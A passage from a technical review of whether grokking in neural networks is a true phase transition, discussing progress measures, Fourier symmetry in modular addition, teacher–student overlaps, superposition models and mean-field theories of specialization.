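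The effect of size is harder to interpret. With modulus 401, networks trained on 30 per cent of the pairs generalized immediately at every weight decay tried, so there was no grokking that could become sharper with size. With modulus 53, they never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Enlarging the task while keeping the same fraction of pairs and the same weight decay can therefore remove the delay before generalization, so anyone studying the effect of size has to decide what to hold constant.

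### Progress measures have a different purpose

The term "progress measure" comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), who studied sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input in this task is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a few unknown positions is odd or even. Knowing all but one of those bits does not help predict the label, so accuracy can stay at chance while a network is finding the right positions. Barak and colleagues proved that training amplifies the relevant mechanism during this time, and proposed measures of the hidden progress. Nanda and colleagues adopted the idea but found their measures by reverse-engineering a trained network.

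A good progress measure improves smoothly and starts to move before performance does. An order parameter, by contrast, is useful because it makes the boundary between phases clear. Magnetization, for example, stays at zero until the magnet cools to its critical temperature. A quantity that rises steadily from epoch 1,400 gives no reason to draw a boundary at epoch 9,400 or anywhere else. Smooth change in restricted loss or excluded loss is therefore evidence for a hidden mechanism, but not for a phase transition.

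Nanda and colleagues call grokking a phase transition in a loose sense, and acknowledge that they have no general notion of criticality that would predict when it will happen. In the magnet, the theory gives both the order parameter and the critical temperature. Restricted loss has no corresponding critical value, and researchers can compute it only after they learn from training which frequencies to keep.

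The formal definition in *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not close this gap. The paper defines a progress measure as a function of the network's parameters and the training step. A second function takes its value and returns yes or no for whether a phenomenon has occurred. Test accuracy meets this definition, as it meets Zhao's definition of an order parameter. The definition also does not require a measure to be smooth or to change early, the two properties that made progress measures attractive.

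### The choice of frequencies

Modular addition has a symmetry that the trained network breaks. Suppose every number n is renamed qn modulo 113, where q is any number from 1 to 112. The renamed addition table is still correct because qa + qb = q(a + b). The network's inputs don't favor either naming, since each number is a separate symbol with its own randomly initialized vector.

Renaming changes the frequencies: a wave of frequency k under the old names has frequency k/q under the new ones, with division modulo 113. Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same pair of waves, so there are 56 distinct frequencies, and a suitable q can turn any of them into any other. For example, q = 14 turns frequency 14 into frequency 1. The five key frequencies become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, and a network that used those five would be just as good.

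Before training, all 56 frequencies have about the same amplitude, apart from random variation. After training, a few have large amplitudes and the rest are close to zero. The amplitudes are candidates for an order parameter in the physicist's sense because the symmetry picks them out without reference to a training curve. Some theories of grokking derive such amplitudes from the equations of learning, and finite-size tests use a related measure of spectral contrast.

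Restricted loss hides this choice because, from the first epoch, it tracks the five frequencies the network ends up using and ignores the others it could have used. The Gini coefficient respects the symmetry because it treats all 56 frequencies alike, much as the magnitude of m treats up and down alike. But it is the least useful of the Fourier measures for early warning, because it rises sharply only during cleanup, together with test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues mention another symmetric option, computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest, and report that its curves are broadly similar to those of the original measure.

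The main embedding difference, proposed by Gu and colleagues, fails this test. It is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, i and i + 1. If a network used one circle of fixed radius, this distance would be about 36 times as large at frequency 56 as at frequency 1, even though renaming the numbers turns one network into the other. It also shrinks whenever weight decay shrinks the whole embedding. Gu and colleagues find that it changes at almost the same time as test loss for moduli of 47, 97, 211 and 379, so it tracks grokking closely but gives little warning.

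### How far the symmetry argument goes

The broken symmetry explains only part of the variation between training runs. Unlike the up and down states of a magnet, which are mirror images, the outcomes of training are not all equivalent. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and renaming connects any one choice to only 55 others. Renaming also cannot change the number of frequencies, which varies between runs. The other four seeds used three or four, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one run and 2, 9, 19 and 31 in another.

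A network can generalize without breaking the symmetry. One that used all 56 frequencies equally would solve the task perfectly, because the cosines would add up to 56 for the correct answer and to −1/2 for every wrong one. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and these came somewhat closer to this solution. With half the neurons switched off at each step, three networks exceeded 99.95 per cent test accuracy with Gini coefficients of only 0.20 to 0.26 for their embeddings. Networks trained with weight decay on 40 to 90 per cent of the pairs ended between 0.62 and 0.80. A high Gini coefficient therefore indicates one kind of solution and does not separate networks that generalize from those that memorize.

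The training set also breaks the symmetry slightly. Renaming maps a random 30 per cent of the table onto a different 30 per cent, so the sample suits some frequencies a little better than others. With about 3,830 training pairs, a wave's average over the sample typically differs from its average over the whole table by about 1 per cent of the wave's amplitude. This acts like a weak magnetic field and would round off a continuous transition. The random initial weights also favour some frequencies, but which ones they favour changes with the seed. If the sample matters, many networks trained on the same pairs from different initial weights would learn the same frequencies more often than expected by chance.

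An experimenter could also remove the bias by choosing a training set that renaming leaves unchanged. Apart from (0, 0), the pairs fall into 114 families of 112, each containing all the multiples (qa, qb) of one pair. Any 34 complete families form such a set and make up about 30 per cent of the table. The experimenter could then vary the weight decay, let each network settle, and measure whether the amplitudes become unequal at a threshold that sharpens as the modulus or width increases. Nanda and colleagues did not design their training runs to answer this question.

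### Other groups

The circular method is a special case of a more general one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on finite groups, which are sets with a rule for combining their elements. Examples include addition modulo 113 and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The paper reports that a network assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. This assignment is called a representation. To score each candidate answer c, the network multiplies the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, in that order, and sums the diagonal entries of the product. The correct answer has the highest score. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate representation.

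For rearrangements of five objects, the main network learned two of the six nontrivial representations, the first around epoch 250 and the second around epoch 50,000. The first records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Chughtai and colleagues report that which representations a network learns, how many it learns and in what order all vary with the random seed and the hyperparameters.

This variation across seeds has a different explanation from the choice of frequencies in modular addition, although the two look similar. The two representations use matrices of different sizes, 1 × 1 and 4 × 4, so no renaming of the elements could turn one into the other. No renaming that preserves this group's rule exchanges any of its representations, so the options are unequal and there is no symmetry between them to break. Variation across seeds is therefore weak evidence of symmetry breaking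 unless someone also identifies the symmetry.

### A measure of collective behaviour

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) make the stronger claim in their title, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures Reveal Grokking Is an Emergent Phase Transition*. During training, they track redundancy, which is information that several neurons each carry, and synergy, which is information available only from a group of neurons together. They attribute grokking to synergy among the neurons.

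A peak in synergy during training can show that neurons have begun to work together, but not that they do so at a phase transition. Synergy is an attractive candidate for an order parameter because phase transitions in physics involve many interacting parts and the Fourier measures don't directly measure interactions, but synergy doesn't require many parts. For example, suppose two bits are random and a third records whether they differ. Neither random bit helps predict the third on its own, but together they determine it, so synergy is as high as it can be for three bits, without any large-size limit.

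### Tests of advance warning

These quantities might still predict grokking even if they are not order parameters. The evidence for the weight norm is mixed. In the main experiment on modular addition, it began to fall well before test accuracy rose, but *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, reports that the norm typically shifts at or after the transition.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested several measures on a simpler task, deciding whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. In four runs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. Excluded loss turned upwards only near the transition. Of two measures adapted from Barak and colleagues, the distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early, and the hidden feature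 for the correct rule grew only when test loss fell.

Restricted loss therefore does not move early in every task that shows grokking, even though it does in modular addition. It is also uncertain how far the new result generalizes. Lin and Wang kept only runs with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a quick rise, which left 105 of 1,000 candidates. This filter favours networks that change late and suddenly.

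In the same study, Lin and Wang found an earlier signal by perturbing the networks. They changed the weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. Changes made early in the plateau had no consistent effect. Later in training, increases in weight decay brought generalization forward and decreases delayed it, with larger changes having larger effects. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 per cent, while the weight norm was still nearly constant. They found a similar pattern in sparse parity and in addition modulo 67, where they did not filter the runs.

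Physicists often study a magnet in a similar way, by measuring its response to a small field. However, this method cannot give a warning during training, because the response is a shift in the time of generalization and the experimenter has to continue the perturbed runs until they generalize. The ordering describes the network at epoch 5,000, but the experimenter can observe it only several thousand epochs later.

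Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that the commutator defect, which can be computed during training, rises before grokking. The defect measures how much the order of two training steps matters. To compute it, one takes a gradient step on batch A and then on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order from the same starting point, and divides the distance between the two results by the product of the lengths of the first steps. The defect rose before grokking in all 15 grokking runs on a nested-bracket task and in 11 of the 12 on SCAN, which requires translating commands into action sequences. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, it rose 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking.

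Xu fits the lead time on SCAN as 0.149 times the grokking time to the power 1.18, and the fit explains 99 per cent of the variance. That percentage is less impressive because most of the variation comes from changing the learning rate. A lower learning rate slows all of training, so the lead time of almost any early event would grow roughly in proportion to the grokking time. The formula also cannot hold for long runs. For the slowest run, which grokked after about 115,000 steps, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training.

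At low learning rates, the lead covers 90 to 97 per cent of the time to grokking. The defect therefore rises within the first tenth of that time, and its rise alone gives little indication of when the network will generalize. Xu's interventions are better evidence that the defect matters. Perturbations that increased it brought grokking forward by about 32 per cent on SCAN and 50 per cent on the bracket task, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the component of the gradient perpendicular to the main path of the weights delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks.

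Nearly all evidence for early warning comes from analyzing completed runs, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A researcher who already knows that a run grokked can search for whichever measure changed first. A fair test would choose the measure and its alarm threshold in advance, predict a time for each new run, and count the alarms in runs that never generalize.

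## Evidence from solvable models: overlaps between features

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted loss only after finding the key frequencies in a trained network. In a teacher–student model, the theorist knows the correct weights before training starts and can measure how close the network is to them using an overlap, the normalized dot product of two weight vectors. When the inputs have many dimensions, a few overlaps determine the network's error, so the term "order parameter" fits them better than it fits a statistic picked from a learning curve.

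### A student and its teacher

The teacher is a network with fixed, usually random, weights. It labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on the labelled examples. In the simplest case both have a single weight vector, J for the student and B for the teacher, and output its dot product with the input. If the N components of the input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of half the squared error is

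½(Q − 2R + T),

where Q = J·J, R = J·B and T = B·B. These three numbers fix the error, however many weights there are.

The same reduction works for networks with nonlinear hidden units. The error depends on an input only through its dot products with the weight vectors. For large N these dot products follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which is completely specified by their covariances, the overlaps. If student and teacher each have K hidden units, K² student–teacher overlaps and K(K + 1)/2 student–student overlaps can change. For K = 3 that makes 15 numbers, however many components the input has.

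A large N also removes most of the randomness from the overlaps. Two unrelated directions have an overlap of about 1/√N, which is 0.03 for a thousand dimensions and 0.001 for a million, so an overlap of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance. During training, each example shifts the overlaps by an amount of order 1/N, and over N examples the random parts of these shifts largely cancel. The overlaps therefore concentrate, as the magnetization of a large magnet does, and follow almost the same course in every run with the same starting values.

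### The plateau and the escape

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed the soft committee machine, a two-layer network that simply adds up the outputs of its hidden units. Training changes only the first layer and uses each example once, so the number of examples serves as time. They divide it by N to get a scaled time α. For student unit i and teacher unit n, the overlap obeys

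dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the student's error (the teacher's output minus the student's) times the slope of unit i's response, yₙ is the input to teacher unit n, and the brackets are an average over inputs. That average is a function of the overlaps, so the equations are closed, meaning the current overlaps determine how the overlaps change, without reference to individual weights. A short companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, writes out the averages explicitly. The equations become exact as N goes to infinity.

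In the main example, the student and teacher each have three hidden units, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and η = 0.1. R is now a student unit's overlap with the teacher unit it eventually matches, and S is its overlap with each of the other two. The plateau values are for a small learning rate.

| | Start | Plateau | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, matched teacher unit | near 0 | 0.26 | 1 |
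| S, other teacher units | near 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| C, two different student units | near 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Q, squared length of a student vector | 0 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Generalization error | high | 0.020 | 0 |

On the plateau, every student vector points equally towards all three teacher vectors, so the three student units are identical. This state is an unstable fixed point. If R rises slightly and S falls by half as much, R − S grows exponentially and each student unit specializes in one teacher unit. The generalization error doesn't change to first order in R − S, so R − S is already growing while the error curve is still flat.

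Saad and Solla's formula for the growth rate implies that at η = 0.1 the difference grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 220 units of α. Each tenfold reduction in the initial asymmetry therefore lengthens the plateau by about 500 units. They started the student–teacher overlaps below 10⁻¹². Random initialization would typically produce overlaps this small only in a network with about 10²⁴ inputs. A network with a thousand inputs would leave the plateau much sooner.

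Swapping two hidden units leaves the student's output unchanged. This permutation symmetry is present at the plateau but lost in the final state, where each hidden unit is paired with its own teacher unit. Small differences in the initial weights determine which of the six equivalent pairings the student reaches. This is symmetry breaking in the strict sense, with R − S as its order parameter.

The escape is a dynamical transition away from a saddle, like the one in the two-weight example, rather than a thermodynamic phase transition. It happens over training time, and although the equations already describe infinite N, their solutions are smooth. From any given starting asymmetry, R − S therefore grows without a singularity at any α. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (1997), a review, describes the plateau as a fixed point with one weakly repelling direction, and notes that on-line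 learning, in which examples arrive one at a time, usually has no energy function from which to calculate a free energy.

The learning rate η acts as a control parameter in this model. To leading order in 1/K, the perfect solution is stable only for η below about 5.4/K, or about 1.8 for K = 3 units. Below that limit the error decays exponentially to zero, and above it the student cannot converge to the perfect solution however long it trains. This limit separates different long-run outcomes of training, whereas the escape from the plateau happens before training reaches its long-run outcome.

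### Specialization in equilibrium

A phase transition in the physicist's sense appears when the student trains with noise on a fixed set of P examples until its weights reach equilibrium. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) gave each possible student a probability proportional to exp(−βPεₜ), where εₜ is the student's training error and the temperature 1/β sets the amount of noise.

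This probability has to compete with the number of students of each kind. For a single weight vector of fixed length, the fraction of directions that have overlap R with the teacher behaves like (1 − R²)^(N/2). With a thousand inputs and R = 0.5, that is about one in 10⁶². Specialized students make smaller errors, but they are extremely rare, and which kind dominates depends on the amount of data. The equilibrium overlaps minimize the free energy

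f = αKε − s,

where ε is the generalization error, s is the entropy per input dimension and α = βP/(NK). This α is the number of examples per weight multiplied by the inverse temperature, so it is a control parameter and no longer a time. Biehl and colleagues took the limit of high temperature and correspondingly many examples, where training error and generalization error coincide and the calculation is exact.

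For two hidden units, R equals S until α reaches about 23.7. Beyond that point, |R − S| grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the critical value, the same law as for the magnet. With three or more units, the transition is first-order. For K = 5, a specialized solution appears as a local minimum at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the global minimum at 46.6. The unspecialized solution remains a local minimum up to 62.8.

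Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. With two units, relabelling the student's units exchanges R and S, so the free energy can contain only even powers of R − S, as in Landau's theory of the magnet. With three or more, relabelling cannot turn a unit that favours one teacher unit into a unit that avoids it, so odd powers are possible. A cubic term generally makes a transition first-order.

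Biehl and colleagues call these transitions the counterparts of the on-line plateaus because both come from the same permutation symmetry. But below the critical α, an equilibrium student remains unspecialized however long it trains, because that state has the lowest free energy. Saad and Solla's student eventually leaves its plateau, given a small learning rate and some initial asymmetry, because new examples keep arriving. An experimenter can tell the two situations apart by holding the data fixed and continuing to train.

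Monte Carlo simulations with N = 50 inputs and two hidden units produced unspecialized students at α = 15 and specialized ones at α = 40. Simulations with four hidden units gave the corresponding result. These results agree qualitatively with the theory at a moderately low temperature. Because the simulations use only one value of N, the evidence that the change becomes a true singularity comes from the derivation.

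Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, give a critical number of training samples for a network that outputs the sign of the sum of its hidden units, each of which is +1 or −1. The student is given the teacher's architecture and weight distribution, and it averages over all weights compatible with the data, which is optimal. With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, specialization sets in continuously at about 2.04 samples per input dimension. With less data, the best estimates of the two weight vectors are identical.

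Aubin and colleagues proved the underlying formula, including the concentration of the overlaps, under one unproven technical assumption. They also tested it with approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly refines an estimate of each weight. The algorithm's results, averaged over ten problems with 10,000 inputs, closely matched the predicted curves. Networks with linear units have no specialization transition.

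The order of the transition depends on more than the architecture. If the teacher's weights can only be +1 or −1, the optimal error for two hidden units drops abruptly to zero at about 1.54 samples per dimension. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) finds a continuous specialization transition at α ≈ 2π (in its own scaling), whereas Biehl and colleagues found a first-order transition for every K above 2. In the 2025 paper, the learning curves for 10 and for a million hidden units coincide beyond the transition.

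Experiments can also miss a first-order transition. When K is large, Aubin and colleagues find that the specialized solution becomes optimal at about 7.65K samples per dimension, but the message-passing algorithm stays on a plateau with an error of about 0.28 until the number of samples per dimension is of order K². Theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better in this setting. Biehl and colleagues' unspecialized solution likewise remains a local minimum until the number of examples is of order NK². An experiment that gradually adds data could therefore record a jump at a much larger dataset size than the one where the free energies cross, or no jump at all.

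### Positional and semantic attention

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to attention. An attention layer can mix tokens according to their positions in the sentence or their content, and Cui and colleagues compared how well each method fits the training data as the amount of data grows.

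Sentences in this model have two tokens, each a random Gaussian vector with d components. The student marks the tokens' positions by adding a fixed vector p to the first and subtracting it from the second. It projects both tokens onto one trainable vector w and multiplies the projections to score each pair of tokens. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights. The teacher combines two rules. The first scores the tokens by content in the same way, using a hidden vector w*. The second always gives a token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on its neighbour. A parameter ω sets the share of the positional rule, which is 30 per cent in the main example.

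Two overlaps describe what the student has learned. The overlap θ between w and w* measures the semantic mechanism, and the overlap m between w and p measures the positional one. The control parameter α = n/d is the number of training sentences divided by the dimension. As n and d go to infinity together, the overlaps at each minimum of the training loss converge to values that solve a finite set of equations. Cui and colleagues found two relevant minima, a positional one with θ = 0 and m > 0, and a semantic one with θ > 0 and m = 0.

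The positional minimum has the lower training loss below a critical value of α, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. The transition is first-order, since both minima exist on either side of the crossing and the overlaps jump when the global minimum switches from one to the other. A larger ω raises the critical α because the semantic part of the task is harder to detect. Reversing the sign of w never changes the output, because w enters each score twice. The student has to take one of the two signs in both phases, so symmetry does not distinguish them.

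Cui and colleagues tested the theory by running gradient descent with d = 1,000 and averaging over 24 instances. The measured overlaps agreed well with the predictions. However, they started the student at p below the predicted threshold and at w*, the answer it was supposed to learn, above it. The jump in the plotted overlaps therefore follows from the choice of starting point, and the experiment does not show that training finds the semantic mechanism. A better test of the threshold is the difference in final training loss between the two starting points, which they measured over a range of α and ω. This difference changed sign close to the predicted line.

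At α = 1.5, with 30 runs for each size d from 10 to 500, the overlaps at each minimum clustered more tightly as d increased, which supports the claim that they concentrate. From random initial weights, training could end in either minimum or get stuck in a third, so the theory locates a transition in the loss landscape but doesn't predict which minimum gradient descent will find.

The switch in mechanism does not guarantee good performance. Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear layer that can use only positions. In the main example, the linear layer predicted better throughout the positional phase, and in every setting they tried, attention overtook it only at or above the critical α. Using the point where attention overtakes the linear layer to locate the transition could therefore place it too late.

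### Deeper attention and wider layers

The model has one attention layer, one trainable direction and random tokens with no grammar. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to several attention layers in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*. They showed that if each layer's weights are tied and low-rank (confined to a few directions), the network is equivalent to a model whose output depends on each token only through a few projections, so a finite set of overlaps can still describe learning. For sample sizes proportional to the dimension, they derived sharp thresholds for how much data a student needs to predict better than chance, both for the optimal student and for message passing.

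Wide networks are harder to analyse because the classical theory keeps the number of hidden units fixed while the input dimension grows. In practical networks, both are large. If both are 560, there are 313,600 student–teacher overlaps, and the number grows with the network. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, therefore follow the distribution of the overlaps rather than each overlap separately.

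Early in training, the overlaps form a bell curve, and its first two moments are enough to predict the loss. The student learns the linear part of the teacher's function, then the quadratic part. The loss then reaches a plateau, where the student's weights match the teacher's only up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units, so no individual overlap is large. Later, individual student units align with individual teacher units, and some overlaps no longer fit the bell curve. The two moments are then no longer enough to predict the loss, and Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of equations to replace them.

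To detect this specialization, they try every way of pairing student units with teacher units and use the pairing with the largest total overlap, so the result doesn't depend on how the units are labelled. The broken symmetry is only approximate, because a rotation preserves the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function but not the higher-order parts. Those parts favour matched units from the start, but they have little effect while all the overlaps are small.

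The time to specialization depends on r, the lowest order above 2 in the expansion of the hidden units' response in a standard set of polynomials. At a fixed learning rate, the required number of examples grows as k^(1 + r/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, where k is the width. For r = 3, doubling the width (and the input dimension with it) multiplies this number by almost 6. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the scaling for r from 3 to 6 in networks with up to 560 units. Like finite-size scaling, the comparison varies size, but it tests when specialization begins, not whether it becomes sharper.

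In one of their examples, the student can generalize without specialization. If the units' response has only linear and quadratic parts, the student's error falls to zero while its weights remain a rotated version of the teacher's. Generalization therefore does not require large individual overlaps, just as a network can solve modular addition without favouring a few frequencies.

### Features that share dimensions

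Overlaps can also compare vectors inside one network. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. Their model compresses n feature values x into m hidden numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. Column i of W is the vector wᵢ that represents feature i. The loss is the squared difference between x and y, with each feature weighted by its importance. The control parameters are the relative importance of the features and their sparsity, which is the probability that a feature is zero in a given input.

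If two feature vectors are perpendicular, neither feature interferes with the other. If they overlap, an active feature produces a false signal in the other's output. The network can tolerate this when features are rarely active together, and Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement superposition. They measure it with the dimensionality of a feature,

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of wᵢ and the sum includes j = i. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have D = ½ each, and three spread evenly around a plane have D = ⅔ each. A feature that the network ignores has a zero vector, and its D counts as 0.

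The smallest phase diagram has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can ignore the extra feature, give it the dimension at the expense of the other feature, or store both as an opposite pair. A simplified calculation shows why the best choice jumps. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the extra one has importance I, no greater than 1. If the network ignores the extra feature and always outputs its average, the loss is

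I(p/3 − p²/4).

If it stores them as an opposite pair of unit length with no offsets, it makes errors only when both are active, and the loss is

p²(1 + I)/6.

The two losses are equal at p = 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is about 0.57 for I = 1, 0.44 for I = 0.5 and 0.16 for I = 0.1, so a less important feature has to be sparser before storing it lowers the loss. When p falls below the threshold, the extra feature's vector changes from length 0 to length 1, and the two features' dimensionalities change from 1 and 0 to ½ each. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at the threshold, but its slope with respect to p changes abruptly. For I = 1, the slope is 0.38 just below the threshold and 0.05 just above.

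The full model can also adjust the lengths of the vectors and the offsets. Elhage and colleagues report discontinuous changes in the best weights, both in their theoretical diagram and in trained networks, and identify a first-order phase change from the kink in the optimal loss. The minimizer jumps, as it does in the three-weight product with weight decay. The model has only two features, so this jump does not involve a large-system limit.

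When a network represents three features in two dimensions, two of them can share a dimension as an opposite pair. The extra feature has a dimensionality of ½ if it is in the pair, and 1 if the other two form the pair and leave it a dimension of its own. The network uses superposition in both cases, so the overlap of one chosen feature can miss a rearrangement among the others.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies the model to many equally important features, of which only a small fraction is active at once. It distinguishes partial representation, in which the network leaves out some features, from full representation. If the number of represented features r is at most m, their vectors can all be perpendicular. Once r exceeds m, some must overlap, because m dimensions allow only m perpendicular directions. Since this overlap follows from geometry, a claim of a phase transition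 would have to concern how r changes with sparsity, and whether that change sharpens as n and m grow together. Researchers also use the model to study stages of training through the geometry of its loss landscape.

### Overlaps without a teacher

All of these overlaps require a known solution to compare the network with. In the teacher–student models this is the teacher, and in the superposition model the true features are the components of the input. Rubin and colleagues specify the target function in their theory of grokking, so they can also use an overlap. Modular addition is an intermediate case, in which the list of possible frequencies is known. A language model trained on text has no known teacher and no agreed list of features. Researchers can estimate features from its activations, but the resulting overlaps depend on the estimation method.

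An observer without access to the teacher could still compute the overlaps among the model's own weight vectors, but these can be late indicators. In Saad and Solla's example, the student–teacher overlaps R and S separate first, and the student–student overlaps Q and C separate only later, so the observer would miss the start of specialization.

Another substitute is to train several students on the same data and measure how much they overlap with one another. In the setting of Aubin and colleagues, the average overlap between two students drawn at random from those compatible with the data exactly equals the average overlap between one student and the teacher. This result requires drawing the students using the teacher's architecture and weight distribution, which nobody knows for human text.

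Outside that setting, students can be correlated with one another without having learned the teacher's features. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* describes a transition at a critical amount of data, where an order parameter for the correlations between students trained on the same examples becomes nonzero while R − S remains zero. The training error jumps slightly at this transition, but the generalization error does not change.

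## Evidence from theory: deriving grokking as a phase transition

Rubin and colleagues derived the location of a transition from the equations of two networks that can grok, instead of looking for it in training curves. In their main model, a network learns from a known teacher, and they track how overlap with the teacher is distributed across the hidden neurons. At a critical amount of data or noise, some neurons jump to the teacher's direction while the rest stay where they were.

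### The overlap of a single neuron

The teacher has one weight vector, w*, of length 1. With z = w*·x, the correct output for an input x is

z + ε(z³ − 3z).

The linear part is easy to learn, but the cubic part, whose strength is ε, is much harder. The student sums the outputs of N hidden neurons. Neuron i contributes aᵢ erf(wᵢ·x), where erf is an S-shaped function similar to tanh. Training applies weight decay and adds random noise to every step until the weights reach equilibrium.

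A neuron affects the others only through the network's total output. If many neurons have small output weights, this total barely fluctuates, and one can replace it with its average, much as Weiss did with the neighbours of a spin. All the neurons then have the same probability distribution. This distribution depends on the network's remaining error, which itself depends on the distribution, so one has to solve for both together.

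The order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the overlap of a neuron's input weights with the teacher. For inputs with d components, its negative log probability is d·Ŝ(Φ), apart from a constant. At the weight decay used in the experiments,

Ŝ(Φ) = Φ² − (u/π) r (b − cr)², with r = Φ²/(1 + Φ²).

Here b and c measure how much of the linear and cubic parts the network still gets wrong. Weight decay supplies the Φ² term, which favours an overlap of zero. The other term favours neurons that point along the teacher, because they reduce the remaining error. Its strength is

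u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. More data or less noise raises u. Extra neurons lower it, because each one then has a smaller output weight.

The factor d makes the transition sharp. Suppose Ŝ has a second minimum 0.05 above the one at zero. Ignoring the widths of the minima, a neuron is about 1,800 times less likely to be at the second minimum than at zero if d is 150, and about 3.3 million times less likely if d is 300. For ε = −0.3, the lowest minimum is at zero until u reaches about 30.2. Two other minima, which Rubin and colleagues place at roughly Φ = +1 and Φ = −1, then become as deep as the one at zero.

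The two new minima are equivalent, since reversing the signs of both aᵢ and wᵢ leaves the output unchanged. Some neurons settle in each, so the average of Φ over a large network is zero before and after the transition. The change is visible only in the distribution of Φ, or in a quantity such as Φ² that ignores the sign.

### A mixture of neurons

Just past the transition, the network is in a mixed phase, like water and vapour coexisting in a shrinking container. Neurons that move to the outer minima start to learn the cubic part of the task. This reduces the remaining error, which had drawn neurons to those minima, so the outer minima stop getting deeper. Just enough neurons move to keep all three minima equally deep. As u increases further, a growing fraction of neurons point along the teacher, until the minimum at zero becomes shallower than the outer two.

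The first-order jump therefore occurs in individual neurons. The network's output changes gradually from the critical point onwards. An experimenter who recorded only the test error would see a kink in its curve and might call the transition continuous.

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory at four sizes. Its predictions become exact only if width, input dimension and data grow together while the output weights shrink, in proportions that keep u fixed.

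| Relative size | Neurons | Input dimension | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 88 | 53 | 375 |
| 1/2 | 350 | 106 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 700 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 212 | 6,000 |

At each network size, they trained 200 networks, spread over 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs. The cubic part of the output stayed small at high noise and began to grow as the noise fell to near σ² = 0.18, with a sharper change in larger networks. Putting σ² = 0.18 and the settings for 700 neurons into the formula for u gives 30.2, as predicted. The measured distribution of overlaps also approached the theoretical curve as the networks grew, even for rare values.

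This is much stronger evidence than one steep curve because the model fixes the order parameter in advance, the noise is a true control parameter, and the change sharpens in the predicted direction. But the experiment used only five noise variances (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30), so the measurements place the change between 0.15 and 0.20 but cannot show that it occurs at 0.18. The input dimension, which controls the sharpness, varied only by a factor of four. The theory is reliable only up to the transition, so the experiment does not test a detailed prediction for the mixed phase.

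The jump reduces the data needed to start learning the cubic part. In the standard theory of infinitely wide networks, where the hidden features stay fixed during training, learning it would take about 500,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues' networks began to learn it with 3,000. They suggest that the linear part helps by drawing neurons towards the teacher's direction, which then makes the cubic part learnable. They conjecture that the required data grows in proportion to d instead of d³.

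### Fourier amplitudes in modular addition

For addition modulo a prime P, the order parameters are the squared Fourier amplitudes of a neuron's input weights, with one for each of the two input numbers at every frequency. The two are equal at the minima that matter, so a single value q describes each frequency. Because renaming the numbers exchanges the frequencies, they all have the same negative log probability,

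P(q − a²uq² + γq³/3).

Here a is the fraction of the correct output that the network has not learned (Rubin and colleagues give it a minus sign), and u is now 2σₐ²P²/(Nσ⁴). The term in q makes zero a local minimum for every value of u, as in the chain of three weights with weight decay, so a new minimum can replace it only through a jump.

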